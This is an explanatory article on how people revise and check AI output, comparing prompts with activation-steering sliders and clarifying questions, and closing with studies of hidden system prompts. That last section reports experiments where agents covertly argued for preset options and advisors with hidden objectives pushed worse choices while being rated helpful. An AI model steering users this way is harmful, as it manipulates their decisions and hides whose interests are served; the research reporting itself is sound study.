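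People soon become unable to check everything a model writes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the work week, or all of it if the agents' output doubled. Employees have built tools that show them what the agents are doing, which adds a new kind of work. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them more heavily than most companies do, so an ordinary office is probably some way from this point.

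Reading a model's answer is often not enough to check it, because a well-written summary can give no sign that a study is missing. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives examples of the extra work. Someone who delegates a literature review has to check whether the agent overlooked conflicting evidence, and someone who delegates an analysis has to find out which methods and files it used and whether the results can be reproduced.

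The landlord email is easier to check, because the user can read it in half a minute. But he has no correct answer to consult when he decides whether "I expect a repair by Friday" is firm or rude.

### Revising by prompt and by slider

If the user needs $n$ rounds of revision, his total time is roughly

$$T = d + n\,(w + g + j)$$

where $d$ is the time he takes to decide what he wants, $w$ the time to word an instruction, $g$ the wait for the model and $j$ the time to judge the result. An interface can save time by reducing the number of rounds or by making each round cheaper. In practice the terms overlap, because people often work out what they want while reading the last draft.

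DimSteer, Mallavarapu and Gu's writing tool, replaces the instruction with sliders. It uses activation steering, but it finds its vectors without asking the user to name a trait:

1. The model writes 30 versions of the requested text.
2. The software averages the activations for each version and finds up to three directions in which the versions differ most.
3. A second model reads versions from the two ends of each direction and names the difference.
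4. Each direction becomes a slider, and moving it adds that direction to the model's activations.

For an urgent message asking colleagues to help with a crashed system, the sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness". The user can compare the new draft with the original, reset a slider, or add a slider by typing the name of a trait.

The 16 participants revised five texts with prompts and the same five with sliders. Half started with prompts and half with sliders. Both conditions used Qwen3.5 4B. The ratings in the table are medians on a scale of 1 to 7.

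| Measure | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Average minutes per task | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Median revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Each round took about 43 seconds with the sliders, compared with 98 for a prompt, but the sliders didn't reduce the number of rounds. About 15 of those 43 seconds were spent waiting for the model, so faster hardware could widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether it sped up sliders or prompts more.

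All 16 participants said the sliders controlled things they wanted to adjust. Fifteen disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes in a prompt, and one was neutral. Mallavarapu and Gu interpret this as the advantage of recognition over recall, meaning that people can pick a useful option from a menu more easily than they can come up with it.

That seems right, but the answers probably exaggerate it. Participants had to write down what they wanted to change before they saw the sliders. One wanted "more seriousness" in a message and then recognized "Formality" as what they had meant, so this person already had the preference and could have typed it. Another wanted a storm description to feel more uncomfortable and found a slider called "Dissonance", which is a better example of a word the writer didn't have.

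All 16 participants found the sliders less mentally demanding, so even with this small sample, chance is less of a worry for the effort ratings than who took part and what they did. Eleven participants were between 18 and 24, the texts were short, and everyone could tell which interface was new. The participants also rated their own success, and nobody else judged whether the finished texts were equally good.

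In the slider condition, Mallavarapu and Gu told people to rely on the sliders instead of typing instructions, although the full program allows both. They say this probably made the sliders feel more restrictive than in normal use. It may also have made the sliders look faster, because participants who wanted to add a fact or cut a paragraph couldn't spend time typing instructions for it.

Much of the benefit may also come from having suggestions, whatever their source. In a small test, eight people compared the names of DimSteer's sliders with names that GPT-5.6 Luna suggested for the same texts. They judged 81% of DimSteer's names useful and 84% of Luna's, but found more of DimSteer's names both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%). The participants saw only the names and didn't use the sliders. Still, a chatbot that offered "firmer, warmer or shorter?" under its draft might provide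 much of the help without access to the model's activations.

### Matching a preference the user didn't type

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested sliders on advice instead of style. Fourteen people used four chatbots to choose a gift, plan a vacation, find a restaurant and pick recipes. Each task had one relevant preference, such as budget or luxury for the gift, which participants had rated from 1 to 10 beforehand. The chatbots all ran on Gemma 2 9B and started with no information about the user.

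The table shows how closely the chatbots' answers followed those ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation.

| Chatbot | How it learned the preference | Correlation with the user's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The user typed it | 0.11 |
| Learn | Software inferred it from the user's complaints and praise | 0.26 |
| Select | The user moved a slider | 0.46 |
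| Calibrate | The user chose between pairs of answers before the conversation | 0.59 |

For the three steered chatbots together, the correlation was 0.44. Yet participants didn't rate them significantly higher than the prompt-only chatbot for satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of using them again, but they expected the steered chatbots to remember their preferences better.

Every participant rated one of the steered chatbots highest for likely future use, though they disagreed about which. If they had chosen at random among the four chatbots, the chance of nobody choosing the prompt-only one would have been only about 2%. So people may well like some form of steering, even though an average over all participants hides it. Some wanted to set the slider themselves, and others preferred to talk and let the software adjust. One participant found the displayed percentages "judgy".

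The better match is harder to interpret because the slider told users which preference the task was about, while users of the prompt-only chatbot had to think of mentioning it. A plain question such as "What's your budget?" might have closed much of the gap, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was relatively weak because it gave people no help with prompts. The model was also a poor test of prompting. The researchers chose it because, of the five open models in an earlier experiment, it was the only one whose answers on cost changed significantly when they stated a preference in the prompt. Current commercial models should do much better.

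Software also scored the match by comparing the chatbots' answers with Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive restaurants. An answer can resemble reviews of expensive restaurants and still recommend a bad one, which may partly explain why a closer match didn't make people more satisfied.

A preference set in advance can be wrong. The calibration step mistakenly registered one participant as strongly preferring cheap gifts, so this person had to prompt repeatedly for more luxurious ones to counteract the steering. Other users also corrected their settings with prompts. With the Calibrate chatbot, steering strength had almost no correlation (0.04) with what the answers finally expressed, although the answers fitted people's preferences best.

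### What people still want to type

Prompting requires no controls to be prepared in advance. The user can ask for an email that mentions the two earlier repairs, leaves out the argument about the deposit and ends with a date, even if no designer foresaw such a request. A slider controls only what a person or an algorithm has assigned to it. In an earlier evaluation of DimSteer's method, eight people requested 245 stylistic changes to 20 texts. The two strongest directions covered about 44% of these changes, so more than half would still have needed words, even though the sliders are meant for style.

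Fourteen of the 16 DimSteer participants said the sliders took less effort, but only nine felt more in control with them. They split evenly on which interface they would use for their own writing, and several asked for both interfaces at once. They were also unsure whether a slider changed only what its label described (median rating 4.5 out of 7), and 13 used the view that marks changes between drafts.

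Several interfaces combine the two by turning parts of a prompt into controls. Mallavarapu and Gu describe four of them:

| Interface | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| DirectGPT | Edit a selected part of the output directly |
| PromptCanvas | Arrange parts of the prompt and the task as widgets |
| Malleable Prompting | Adjust preferences from the prompt with sliders, switches and menus |
| Dynamic Prompt Middleware | Refine the request with controls that software generates for it |

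With Malleable Prompting, the user could write "make it firm but polite" and then adjust how firm. That makes revising easier but doesn't help someone who can't think of "firm". Dynamic Prompt Middleware can suggest options the user hasn't mentioned. Controls that only rewrite the prompt work with closed models, unlike sliders that steer activations. But they have the same weaknesses as prompts. Moving a control from "slightly" to "very" changes a word, and the reply may change more or less than the user expects.

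A model can also generate clarifying questions, which the user can answer in a few words without having to guess what information it needs. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude requested clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. Suppose an answer takes the user ten seconds, and a revision takes the 98 seconds measured for prompts in the DimSteer study. A question then saves time on average if it prevents a revision more than about one time in ten. Questions about details he doesn't care about wouldn't prevent enough revisions, and the 16.4% figure doesn't separate them from useful ones.

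An interview can replace most of the work of writing a prompt. For Anthropic's *project deal*, an experiment in which AI agents traded goods on behalf of 69 employees, Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, what they would pay and how the agent should negotiate. The answers then shaped the agent's system prompt. This spared the employees from having to learn how to write one, though they still needed to know what their old things were worth to them.

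### Leans that users can't see

The operator's system prompt can influence the user while he believes he is the one giving instructions.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on this with 50 professional analysts. They used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative and had to recommend expanding it or ending it. On the way, they faced four choices with two defensible options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

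| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level, or compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the program |
| How to weight farms | By production, or equally |

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. A hidden system prompt instructed the agent to argue for that option, but also to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data were clearly against that option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study.

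The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices. Someone who ignored the agent completely would still match a coin flip half the time, so 86% overstates its influence somewhat. If a share $f$ of choices followed the agent and the analysts made the rest independently, then

$$f+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-f)=0.86 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=0.72$$

The coin flip would then have decided about 72% of the choices. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a matching effect, in which an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the other one.

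Many of these analysts probably had no opinion to begin with. In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. But the agent also changed the minds of analysts who had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which wasn't statistically significant. But the earlier choices can decide the result. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Suppose the program raises yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs per hectare by 3%. It passes if productivity is measured per hectare but fails if it is measured per dollar, because the gain is then only about 2%. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted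 82% of the recommendations from the leans on the four earlier choices alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's position in advance. A manager who reads such a report sees an expert's reasons and signature, and has no way of knowing that a coin toss decided which position the agent argued for.

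An agent told to argue for one side isn't a typical assistant, so the 86% doesn't measure how much people defer to ordinary ones. The study also used only one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had two years or less of professional experience. But IT之家 reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect. Avoiding the agent to stay independent would also have meant slower and worse work. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws and the median time was 90 minutes, compared with 6% and 65 minutes with AI.

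A system prompt can serve the operator at the user's expense. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people took advice on financial or emotional decisions. Some of the advisors had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. These advisors raised the share of people who preferred that option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Most people still called them helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% said so of the two kinds of manipulative advisor, compared with 97.5% for the honest one. An operator or regulator would therefore get only a weak warning of manipulation from satisfaction ratings.

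The engineer who writes "Point out the user's mistakes" has the same kind of influence, because her wording helps determine what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before giving their own, and the engineer could write either rule into her system prompt. Users can do some of this themselves by noting their own view before they ask and by asking for the best case against the answer. But they have to notice that there is a choice to make, and in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

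Operators could also publish their system prompts. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suggests that a company's system prompt could show whether the company acts on the values it advertises, and imagines citizens voting on parts of their government's prompt. She also warns that everyone's decisions could become too alike. Publishing a prompt would reveal only the leans that somebody wrote into it. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so a hundred analysts who used it could agree with one another even though nobody had told it what to favor.
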